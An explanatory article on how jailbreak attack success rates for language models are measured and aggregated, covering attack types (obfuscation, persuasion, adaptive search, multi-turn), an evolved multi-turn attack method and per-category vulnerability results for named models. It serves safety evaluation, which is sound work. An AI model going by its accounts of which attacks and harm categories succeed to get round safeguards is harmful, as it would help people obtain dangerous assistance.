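# What a Single Attack Success Rate Hides About the Weaknesses of Different AI Models

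## What is an attack success rate?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attacker gets an AI model to do something it should refuse. Researchers measure it by attacking the model many times and counting the successes. It is the usual measure of how well a language model resists misuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to test them, and 66 of those papers reported an ASR. Developers and researchers often average the results over every kind of harm and attack in the test to get a single percentage for each model, called its headline figure.

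### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, some of which would help a person do harm, so developers add safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this training at OpenAI as having two stages. The model first imitates worked examples that pair a request with a good answer, which for some requests is a refusal. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the grades come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls it well established but notes that the feedback can be inconsistent or incomplete. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they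 attack their own models and train them to refuse the attacks that worked.

This training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, so small changes in wording can change whether it refuses. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation but refused the one that was slightly blunter about the purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the scoring to depend on the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In OpenAI's tests, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer and barely changed safety on openly malicious ones.

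A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker changes the wording, the format or the conversation around the request, but not its goal. Most jailbreaks that need only ordinary access to a model fall into four types.

- **Static obfuscation** disguises the request by a fixed recipe, such as encoding it or splitting it into pieces. The recipe stays the same whatever the model replies.
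- **One-shot persuasion** leaves the request readable and supplies a reason to comply, for instance an appeal to authority or a hypothetical setting. The attacker tries once and takes no account of the reply.
- **Adaptive search** makes use of refusals. An attacking model reads the target's reply, rewrites the prompt and tries again, either along a single line or over a branching tree from which it prunes the weak branches.
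- **Multi-turn conversation** spreads the request over several messages that look harmless one by one, with later messages depending on earlier replies.

These types of attack overlap. A search can try out persuasive framings, for example, or steer a conversation. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, describes attacks along overlapping axes. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 272 studies of attacks and defences, lets one method carry several labels. Attackers who can download a model's weights can also use other methods, such as calculating from the model's internals which text will make it comply.

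### How red teaming came to produce numbers

Red teaming means attacking one's own plans or systems to find their faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. Such a team mostly delivers a list of faults. A single successful attack counts as a finding, and nobody needs to know what percentage of attempts failed.

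Early red teaming of language models still had much of this character, though researchers had begun counting. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from AI assistants. The workers produced 38,961 attacks and rated their own success on each from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged these ratings to compare models of different sizes and training. But the workers chose their own topics, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, so the averages reflect what a fairly small group thought of trying.

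A rate that others can reproduce needs a fixed list of goals and fixed rules for what counts as a try and as a success. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to supply these in *HarmBench*. They had found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap. One setting nobody had standardised, how long a reply the tester lets the model write, could by itself move an ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length. It also provided 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories (cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and so on) and a judge trained for the purpose. The judge counts a model's clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the result is faulty, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness, not skill.

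Mazeika and colleagues then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and ranked them by average ASR. They found no model that resisted every attack and no attack that succeeded against every model. The seven categories were about equally hard when averaged over all models, but individual models varied substantially from one category to the next. Many later users adopted the ranking by average.

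Researchers now use HarmBench mainly as a stock of requests to select from. *EvoFlint* (2026) ran 159 of its text behaviours against GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, with a multi-turn attack and a different judge. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a study of how ethical training generalises, used 240 behaviours, dropped the copyright category, and gave a harm rate for each remaining category. Some papers still report a single figure. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives one overall pass rate on 400 HarmBench prompts for a small cybersecurity model, which was 93% with safety instructions and 98.25% with a separate filter as well.

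### One test, step by step

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows how such a test works on three current Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The test starts from a list of 7,826 harmful requests, divided into ten harm categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety, and 55 subcategories. The smallest subcategory has 28 requests and the largest has 599, so the largest counts about 21 times as much as the smallest in a plain average over requests.

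Next, for the persuasion and search attacks, another model rewrites each request. Franco used open-weight models without safety training to do the rewriting, because a model that refused would distort the measurement. The prompt then goes to the target model through the same kind of interface customers use, and the target replies only with text.

A judge decides from the reply whether the attack worked. Depending on the study, the judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model with written criteria or a person, and different judges can label the same reply differently. Franco used a fast scorer during the attack, then submitted every apparent success to five models from five companies and counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

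The last step is division:

ASR = confirmed jailbreaks ÷ total attempts × 100%

Against Opus 4.8, a tree-shaped adaptive search succeeded on 667 of 7,826 attempts, or 8.5%. A headline figure has to combine the results of different attacks, and it can vary widely depending on how they are combined. Opus 4.8 faced four attack methods, one of which, a set of six static disguises, accounted for 46,956 attempts and only 80 successes. Pooling all the attempts gives an ASR of 2.0%. Averaging the four methods' rates with equal weight gives 4.8%. Franco pools only the two methods that all three models faced in full, which gives 5.8%. All three figures are correct summaries of the same experiment, and a tester who wanted a lower number could get one by adding attacks that don't work.

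### Attempts and goals

The phrase "attempts, or harmful goals" in the definition conceals a choice of denominator.

Per-attempt ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Per-goal ASR = goals on which at least one attempt succeeded ÷ all goals

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the per-goal rate as the common version and stresses that it is "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". The per-goal and per-attempt rates can differ greatly. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten goals twenty times, and ten of the 200 tries succeed. The per-attempt rate is 5%. The per-goal rate is 100% if each goal had one success, but 10% if all ten successes were on the same goal.

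More tries push the per-goal rate up even when the attack gets no better. Let *p* be the chance that one try at a goal succeeds. A try fails with chance 1 − *p*, so *K* independent tries all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*K*, and the goal falls at least once with chance

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.05 and *K* = 20, the chance that every try fails is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so at least one try succeeds about 64% of the time. With 100 tries, that rises to more than 99%. A model that refuses 19 times out of 20 can therefore do almost nothing to stop a patient attacker, even though a test with one try per goal would give an ASR of 5%.

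Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect without using a jailbreak. They gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. The model complied with none of them when asked once, but when they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one reply that their main judge, a language model scoring content, rated as harmful.

The same effect can make one attack look far better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the other had one. With 392 responses, an attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once on a goal.

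The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the success rate of a single attempt from a published rate for several. Bengio and colleagues put skilled attackers' success rate at about 50% when they get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance of success.

Tries usually aren't independent. In an adaptive attack each try draws on the last one, so the formula is at best a guide there. It also assumes that *p* is the same for every goal, when in fact goals differ. Suppose a model is tested on two goals, one with a 10% chance of success per try and another with no chance at all. The average is 5% per try, as before. After twenty tries the attack has an 88% chance of having succeeded on the first goal and still no chance on the second, so the expected per-goal rate is 44%. It would be 64% if both goals had a 5% chance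 per try. Chouldechova and colleagues observed something of this kind when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies. The success rate for single tries stayed at about 20% at most settings, but the rate over 49 tries kept climbing because more goals had moved from practically no chance to a small one.

Studies also differ in what they count as an attempt. Franco's study counts an entire tree search as one attempt, although the search may send the target many prompts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard formula scores a success as 1 whether it took one query or the whole budget, and proposes a discount for every extra step. For conversations, a tester has to decide how many turns make up an attempt and whether one harmful reply along the way is enough for success. Unlike best-of-many counting, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) accept a jailbreak only if it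 passes every one of *k* repeated evaluations. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered their rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, which they attribute to judges that sometimes changed their verdicts between evaluations.

### What one figure leaves out

Even if a tester settles all of this and states it openly, the headline figure is still an average over harm categories and attack types, in which a success on a weapons request counts the same as a success on a request for an insult. The small cybersecurity model's 98.25% pass rate works out at seven failures in 400 prompts. The percentage would be the same whether those seven were spread over every category or were all requests for malware. The second case would matter a good deal to a deployer (an organisation that builds a product on the model) working in cybersecurity.

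The alternative is a vulnerability profile, which gives a separate success rate for each harm category, each attack type, or each pairing of the two. A profile takes more work to measure and is harder to put in a table of models. The argument for profiles is that models differ in where they are weak, and a single rate per model hides those differences. If all models were weak in the same places and differed only in how weak they were, a single rate for each model and one shared list of hard categories would tell a deployer nearly everything.

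## How can two models with the same rate have different weaknesses?

A headline figure is a weighted mean, and very different sets of numbers can have the same mean. Let *p*_c be a model's attack success rate in harm category *c*, and let *w*_c be the weight of that category, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

headline figure = Σ *w*_c × *p*_c

In a plain average over prompts, each category's weight is its share of the prompts. Test designers therefore set the weights, often without meaning to, when they choose how many prompts each category gets.

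### Where the weights come from

An early safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI tests, has far more prompts about some hazards than others. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) lists 43,090 prompts, of which 27,250 (63%) concern hate and 1,810 (4%) concern suicide and self-harm. The difference came from how the prompts were generated, not from a judgement that hate matters more. Experts wrote 100 short phrases about hate and 90 about suicide and self-harm, then inserted them into sentence templates. The hate templates also had a slot for the names of protected groups, and each name produced more prompts.

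Other tests also had uneven numbers of prompts per category. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier test sets into 44 categories and found more than three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. SORRY-Bench itself has ten prompts in every category. MLCommons has also moved to equal counts, with 24 prompts for each of 11 categories in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026).

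Even when every category has the same number of prompts, the tester still has to decide how to divide the categories. Three of those 11 categories are sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation, which together make up 27% of the prompts. Indiscriminate weapons are a single category, with 9%. If MLCommons split that category into chemical and biological weapons, with 24 prompts each, weapons would make up 17% of the prompts.

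The weight given to each category of request can change the success rate by several points. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports that Mistral-Large, in one set-up, complied with 35.0% of 300 HarmBench requests in six categories. It complied with 72% of the 65 misinformation requests but only 4% of the 25 harassment requests, so the larger category pulled the average up. Giving the six categories equal weight lowers the figure to 30.2% for the same replies.

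The right weights depend on what the figure is for. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that the tester should define in advance. Part of that definition is a "goal distribution", which is how often each harmful goal comes up in the situation of interest. Two testers with different situations in mind can report different figures for one model and both be correct. A tester might also weight categories by how bad a success would be, which requires judging severity as well as frequency.

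### An invented example

Suppose a tester measures these attack success rates for two models. The numbers are made up.

| | Biology | Cyber | Harassment | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both models have an overall rate of 20%, but almost everyone choosing between them should have a preference. If a biosecurity group counts biology ten times as much as either of the other categories, A's weighted rate is (10 × 2 + 50 + 8) ÷ 12 = 6.5%. B's is still 20%, because its rate is the same in every category.

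Suppose a company building a coding assistant expects 80% of the harmful requests to be about cyber, with 10% in each of the other categories. A's attack success rate is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 8 = 41%, and B's is again 20%. A's rate is about twice B's for this company, although it was only about a third of B's for the biosecurity group.

### When the weights cannot change the order

Sometimes one model is better whatever the weights. Write *a*_c and *b*_c for the two models' rates in category *c*. The difference between their headline figures is

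A − B = Σ *w*_c × (*a*_c − *b*_c)

Weights are never negative, so if A's rate is at or below B's in every category, no term in the sum is above zero and A's headline figure cannot be higher than B's. A's figure is lower if its rate is lower in at least one category with a weight above zero.

When each of two models is better in at least one category, their ranking depends on how the categories are weighted. A tester could rank either model first by putting all the weight on a category where it is better, though less extreme weights can also be enough. In the invented example, A is 18 points better on biology and 30 points worse on cyber. If only those two categories counted, A would rank first if biology had more than 30/18 (about 1.7) times the weight of cyber.

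This relation is known as Pareto dominance. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives the usual definition, that one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies a slightly stricter version to rankings based on human preferences, removing a model only if another model beats it on every objective. When the objectives were coding, mathematics and instruction-following, three models remained, and the method does not rank them against each other.

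A single reply can prevent one set-up from dominating another. Of two other Mistral-Large set-ups, the first complied no more often than the second in five of the six categories. In the sixth, harassment, the first complied with one of 25 requests and the second with none. Neither dominates, although harassment would need about eight times the weight of cybercrime and of illegal activity to reverse their order. It therefore helps to ask how unusual the weights would have to be, as well as whether a reversal is possible.

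On capability benchmarks, even fairly ordinary weights can change which model ranks first. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for six benchmarks and checked whether the top model kept its place. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they varied widely. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking even more than the weights did.

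### Separating the level from the pattern

A model's rate in a category can be high because the model is weak in general, because the category is hard for every model, or because this model has a particular problem with this category. Statisticians separate these by splitting each rate into four parts:

rate = overall mean + model level + category difficulty + interaction

The overall mean is the average of every rate in the table. The model level is how far a model's average lies above or below the overall mean, and category difficulty is how far a category's average does. The interaction is what remains of a rate after subtracting the overall mean, the model level and the category difficulty.

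In the invented example the overall mean is 20%, and both models average 20%, so both have a model level of 0. The two models average 11% on biology, 35% on cyber and 14% on harassment. For model A this gives, in percentage points:

| Category | Overall mean | Model level | Category difficulty | Interaction | A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 0 | −9 | −9 | 2 |
| Cyber | 20 | 0 | +15 | +15 | 50 |
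| Harassment | 20 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 8 |

The difficulty and interaction columns match only because there are two models and B has the same rate everywhere. B's interactions are +9, −15 and +6, which are A's with the signs reversed.

An equal-weight average across the categories cancels both the category difficulties and each model's interactions, because each set sums to zero. The headline figure is therefore the overall mean, which is common to every model, plus the model's own level. A and B have the same headline figure, so they have the same level and differ only in their interactions.

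When the weights are unequal, category difficulty and interactions also affect the overall rate. With the coding company's weights, category difficulty adds 0.8 × 15 − 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 × 6 = 10.5 points to both models. The interactions add another 10.5 points to A and subtract 10.5 from B, so A's rate rises to 41% while B's stays at 20%. Because category difficulty shifts every model by the same amount, only interactions can change the models' order.

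Some researchers estimate interactions to study them, and others to remove them. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a red-teaming study of models that take more than text, includes a term for each combination of model, language and form of prompt to test whether a model's weak points change with the language. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates out the interactions between models and tasks to get a cleaner estimate of each model's general ability. That makes sense for a general ranking, but a deployer with one particular use in mind would want to keep the interactions.

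The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose one model has rates of 1% and 2% in two categories and another has 20% and 40%. Both models' rates double from the first category to the second, so there is no interaction when the rates are compared as ratios. In percentage points, the interaction is nearly 5. But the first model has the lower rate in both categories, so no weighting of the categories could reverse the models' order. An interaction is necessary for the order to change, but not sufficient.

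### When the models face different prompts

So far both models have faced the same mix of prompts. If they don't, a model can be better in every category and still have the worse headline figure. Here is another invented case:

| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 90 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |
| Model B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |

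"Hard" here means hard for the model to withstand. Attacks succeed less often against A on both kinds of prompt, but A has the higher overall rate because 90% of its prompts were hard, compared with 10% of B's. Each overall rate is still a weighted mean, but the weights now differ between the models, so the dominance proof no longer applies. Weighting hard and easy prompts equally for both models gives rates of 25% for A and 35% for B.

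This is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of recorded cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. A larger share of Italy's recorded cases were in the older age groups, where death was more likely.

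A model's overall rate must lie between its lowest and highest category rates. If A's highest category rate were below B's lowest, A would have the lower overall rate whatever the mix of prompts. In the example above, A's rates run from 10% to 40% and B's from 20% to 50%. Because these ranges overlap, a difference in mix could reverse the ranking. Testing both models on the same mix prevents this, and a fixed list of prompts keeps the mix the same as long as every model completes the whole list.

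Success rates that are compared with each other don't always cover the same test behaviours. *EvoFlint* compares its attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an earlier one, X-Teaming. EvoFlint's 35.8% success rate covers all 159 behaviours, but X-Teaming had completed only 94 when the evaluation ended, and its reported 20.2% is 19 successes in those 94. Its rate over all 159 could be anywhere from 12% to 53%, depending on the 65 missing behaviours. The comparison assumes that these were similar to the completed ones, which may well be true.

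Mixes also differ when people choose their own targets, as in a public contest where entrants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) divides each model's successful attacks by its total number of chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5% over about 19,600 attempts, but its rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Without the computer tasks, it would still have ranked as the most vulnerable, but by a much smaller margin.

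The encyclopedia cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in less than 3% of cases, but notes that such estimates depend on how the cases are sampled. Attackers who concentrate on whatever seems to be working don't produce a random mix of attacks. The comparison between two models can also reverse more than once. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) considers whether it could reverse each time the data are divided by one more factor. Giving both models the same mix of harm categories therefore doesn't settle the comparison if the mix of attack types still differs.

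### The attacker who can choose

A mean over categories measures how often an attacker succeeds when picking harmful requests at random, in proportion to the weights. An attacker who is free to choose will target the model's weakest category, so the relevant number is the worst-category rate, the highest *p*_c in the profile, which is 50% for A and 20% for B.

A weighted mean and a worst-category rate can rank models differently whatever weights the tester chooses. Suppose three models are tested on two categories. The first has rates of 0% and 60%, the second has 60% and 0%, and the third has 40% in both. The third model has the lowest worst-category rate, but it never has the lowest weighted mean, because either the first or the second model will have a mean of 30% or less.

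In version 0.5, MLCommons set a model's overall grade to the lowest of its seven category grades, to reduce the risk of overstating the model's safety. Five of the 13 models were graded high risk overall, including two that had better grades in some categories. The next version, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes, pools all the replies for the overall grade and also grades each category separately. The chip maker NVIDIA's safety framework for its own models, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, still bases a model's risk score on the highest score among its risk criteria.

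The worst-category rate ignores every other category, so a model at 50% in one category and 0% elsewhere scores the same as a model at 50% throughout. Chance also tends to inflate it. If a model's true rate is 20% in each of 11 categories and a tester tries 24 prompts per category, once each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one category will show a rate of a third or more.

How much choice an attacker has depends on their goal. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't use model A's weakness on cyber and faces its 2% rate on biology. Someone who only wants to embarrass the company running the model can exploit the 50% rate on cyber. But even an attacker with one fixed goal can usually choose the attack type, so a mean over attack types is harder to justify than a mean over harm categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a score that reflects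 this difference by taking the model's least safe response to each test item across several conditions, then averaging over the items. An attacker willing to use any technique and cause any harm needs only the combination of technique and harm where the model is weakest, even if its average rate is low.

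## Do models from different developers fail on different harms?

Real profiles can be as uneven as the invented ones. *EvoFlint*, a September 2026 paper from Reinforce Labs, reports that the same kind of attack worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91% of cybercrime requests and on none of the chemical and biological ones. The other targets were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and older GPT-4o, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B.

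### How EvoFlint builds its record of failures

EvoFlint evolves plans for conversations. A plan is a series of phases, each with an objective and a turn limit, and an attacking model improvises the wording. One plan presents chemical questions as part of a routine safety review at a factory. The attacking model for all four targets was the same version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, altered to suppress its refusals.

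For each of six harm categories, the program keeps an archive of up to 15 plans. In every generation it proposes 15 more per category by revising a plan based on where the conversation went wrong, varying one freely, combining phases from two plans, or inventing a new one. It tries each plan in three conversations of at most ten turns and ends a conversation after three refusals in a row. A single judge, GPT-4o, scores every reply on a five-point scale.

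The program then ranks plans by how often they succeeded and by the most harmful reply they drew at any point, so a plan that partly worked still gets some credit. It also favours plans that differ from those already in the archive, which would otherwise fill up with near-identical plans. After five generations, the archive records which plans work on a model in each category. For GPT-4o, it held 39 plans, with four to ten in each category.

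The researchers applied each category's plans to the HarmBench behaviours in that category, 159 in all. They counted a behaviour as broken if at least one reply got the judge's top score. The results therefore show the share of behaviours broken after several tries at each.

### What the profiles show

The overall attack success rates were 98.7% for GPT-4o, 94.3% for Qwen3-32B, 59.7% for GPT-5.4 and 35.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The category rates are easier to judge alongside the number of behaviours in each category. The category rates in *X-Teaming* (2025), which tested the same behaviours, imply 19 chemical and biological behaviours, 47 on illegal activity and 27 on misinformation. EvoFlint's two cybercrime rates are consistent with a category of about 33 behaviours.

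| Category | Behaviours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 19 | 0% (0) | 47% (9) |
| Illegal activity | 47 | 9% (4) | 36% (17) |
| Cybercrime | about 33 | 91% (30) | 88% (29) |

GPT-5.4 also failed on 23 of 27 misinformation requests (85%). Claude's remaining 23 failures were spread across misinformation, harassment and a general category that includes dangerous advice. These three categories together contain about 60 behaviours.

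In *EvoFlint*'s results for these three categories, Claude and GPT-5.4 both do worst on cybercrime and much better on the other two. This contradicts the paper's description of GPT-5.4 as inverting Claude's pattern. Most of the unevenness is common to both models. Splitting the six rates into overall level, category difficulty and the interaction between model and category gives category difficulties of −22, −23 and +44 percentage points, whereas no interaction is larger than about 13.

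The interactions still matter for some choices. A biosecurity group has a strong reason to prefer Claude, but a company worried about cybercrime has little reason to prefer either model, since the 3-point gap in that category amounts to about one behaviour. Claude's headline figure of 35.8% would badly mislead that company. Cybercrime would need about 16 times the weight of the chemical and biological category for GPT-5.4 to come out ahead on those two categories alone.

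EvoFlint's success rate against the older GPT-4o was at least 96% in every category. A single failure among the 19 chemical and biological behaviours would have lowered that category's rate to about 95%, so EvoFlint must have broken GPT-4o on all of them. The open-weight Qwen resisted at most one. Across the four models, attack success rates therefore range from 0% to 100% on chemical and biological requests, but only from 88% to about 100% on cybercrime. In this test, developers differed far more in how well their models resisted chemical and biological requests than in how well they resisted cybercrime requests.

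Newer models may have closed the cybercrime gap. FAR.AI, a safety research group, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all its attacks seeking help with chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

### Is Qwen's profile uniform?

*EvoFlint* says that GPT-4o and Qwen fall "almost uniformly" across the categories, yet it gives Qwen's lowest category rate as 47%. Both can be true because the category with that rate is small. Qwen's overall attack success rate of 94.3% means that it resisted on nine of the 159 behaviours. It resisted on 53% of the behaviours in its lowest category, and since that is at most nine behaviours, the category has at most 17. It must therefore be either harassment or the general category, as all the others are larger.

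Qwen resisted the attack on eight or nine behaviours in one small category and on at most one across the other five. "Almost uniformly" is accurate for those five, but in the small category Qwen resisted about half the time. Because that category is small, the exception barely changes the overall success rate. GPT-4o resisted on only two behaviours in total, too few to show whether its weaknesses differ by category. A model that fails almost everywhere may still have a better-defended category that a weaker attack would reveal.

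### How far to trust the category rates

Claude's 0% means this search found no attack that worked within its budget. The search ran 225 test conversations per category (15 candidates, with three conversations each, over five generations), and a determined attacker could run more. The researchers say that they stopped when the budget ran out, before the results had levelled off, and that longer runs might find more. With only 19 behaviours, chance could also have affected the rate.

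The method could widen the gaps between categories. The program can improve a plan more easily after a partial answer than after a flat refusal. Early progress in a category can therefore lead to more progress, while the success rate may stay near zero in a category where the first plans fail. The number of plans in the archive also varies by category, so the program may make more attempts at some goals than at others.

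The choice of judge may also affect the comparison. EvoFlint took its five-point scale from X-Teaming, whose version defines the scores by reference to OpenAI's usage guidelines. EvoFlint applied the scale to Claude and Qwen too, and didn't check how the results would change with another judge. X-Teaming found that the judge agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time overall, but agreement could be worse in some categories.

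One definition of success may also not suit every harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable before it does any damage, whereas a harassing message can do harm just by existing. A judge that is lenient about whether instructions work would inflate cybercrime rates relative to harassment rates. This is a bigger problem when comparing two categories on one model than when comparing two models on one category, where the judge applies the same standard to the same requests. The gap between Claude's 0% and GPT-5.4's 47% is therefore firmer evidence of a real difference than the gap between Claude's 0% and its own 91% in another category.

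### A comparison with expert-written prompts

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which used a different test design, gives less support for the idea that models from different developers fail on different harms. Experienced red teamers at Scale AI, a data and testing company, wrote 500 single-message attacks: 180 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 on political violence and terrorism, and 188 on criminal and financial activity. To avoid favouring one developer, they developed about a fifth of the prompts against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest against models from other developers.

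Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply gives specific quantities of a precursor. Three models from different companies answer the questions by majority vote. The percentage of yes answers is the reply's risk score, and the model's average risk score is the mean over all prompts. This average differs from an ASR because a score of 50 could mean that half the replies scored 100 and the rest scored 0, or that every reply scored 50.

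In 2025 the profiles of five open-weight models were almost flat:

| Model | Political violence | Crime and finance | Weapons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 22.7 |

The models' overall scores differ by up to 55 points, while each model's three domain scores are within 5 points of each other. But the domains are broad, so differences within them can cancel out. OpenAI's o3 scored 17.2 overall but 3.6 on illegal weapons, a subdomain with nine prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.2 on biological prompts, only about 4 points above its overall score.

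Knight and colleagues also calculated the average risk score if an attacker could send each prompt to whichever of 26 models gave the most harmful reply. It would be 89.0, compared with 78.05 for DeepSeek R1 alone. The other 25 models add about 11 points because they sometimes give more harmful replies than R1. Some of this gain is due to chance, because random variation raises the highest of 26 scores.

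These scores are now out of date. The current leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, lists an overall risk score for each model and a second score for refusing harmless requests, but no scores by domain. In October 2026, the lowest risk score on Scale Labs, the company's leaderboard site, was 5.78. R1's is 74.39. The gap between the best and worst models is even wider than in 2025, but one risk score per model can't show whether their profiles across domains have diverged.

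*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) extended the test to 1,235 tasks in English and Korean and ran it on 14 newer models. Scores, which now gave more weight to more serious disclosures, ranged from 6 to 51. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were among the lowest, GPT-5.2 was in a middle group, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 were notably higher, so developers clearly still differ in overall score. The results by domain compare languages rather than developers. Asking in Korean lowered the average score by 8 to 13 points in all four domains.

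Lee and colleagues also compared their automated judges with people in each domain. The best judge scored 0.89 for political violence and 0.81 for weapons, where 1 is perfect. So even with detailed questions for each prompt, the judges make more mistakes in some categories than in others.

Neither version of the test can confirm or rule out the weakness on cybercrime, the most striking similarity in EvoFlint's results. Knight and colleagues left offensive cyber operations out of the older version because they are hard to grade automatically and hard to separate from legitimate work. The newer version covers cybercrime only as part of a subdomain on privacy and scams.

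### What could produce such profiles?

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that developers build extra safeguards for particular domains. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced input and output classifiers that it said were aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has described monitors for biological misuse in its products since 2025.

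Tests with ordinary questions show that such safeguards can be concentrated in particular subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when the testing company Vals AI counted its refusals as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

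*EvoFlint* attributes Claude's 0% to safeguards of this kind, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this. A refusal by the model and a block by a separate filter would both count as a failed attack. HarmBench's chemical and biological category also includes illegal drugs, which a weapons filter might well let through, yet Claude resisted on all 19 behaviours. A weapons filter is also unlikely to explain most of Claude's low rate on illegal activity. Refusal training probably contributed. GPT-5.4 failed on nine of the 19 behaviours despite OpenAI's attention to biology, so announcing a safeguard for a domain doesn't guarantee a low rate there.

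Safety training data could also make a model resist some harms better than others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* compares models that had safety training on a representative range of harms with models trained only on harassment. In one of four sets of models, both groups complied with 1% of HarmBench's harassment requests, but the broadly trained models complied with 5.8% of cybercrime requests and the harassment-only models with 37.3%. Across all four sets, the broadly trained models complied with 6% to 20% of cybercrime requests and the harassment-only models with 24% to 39%.

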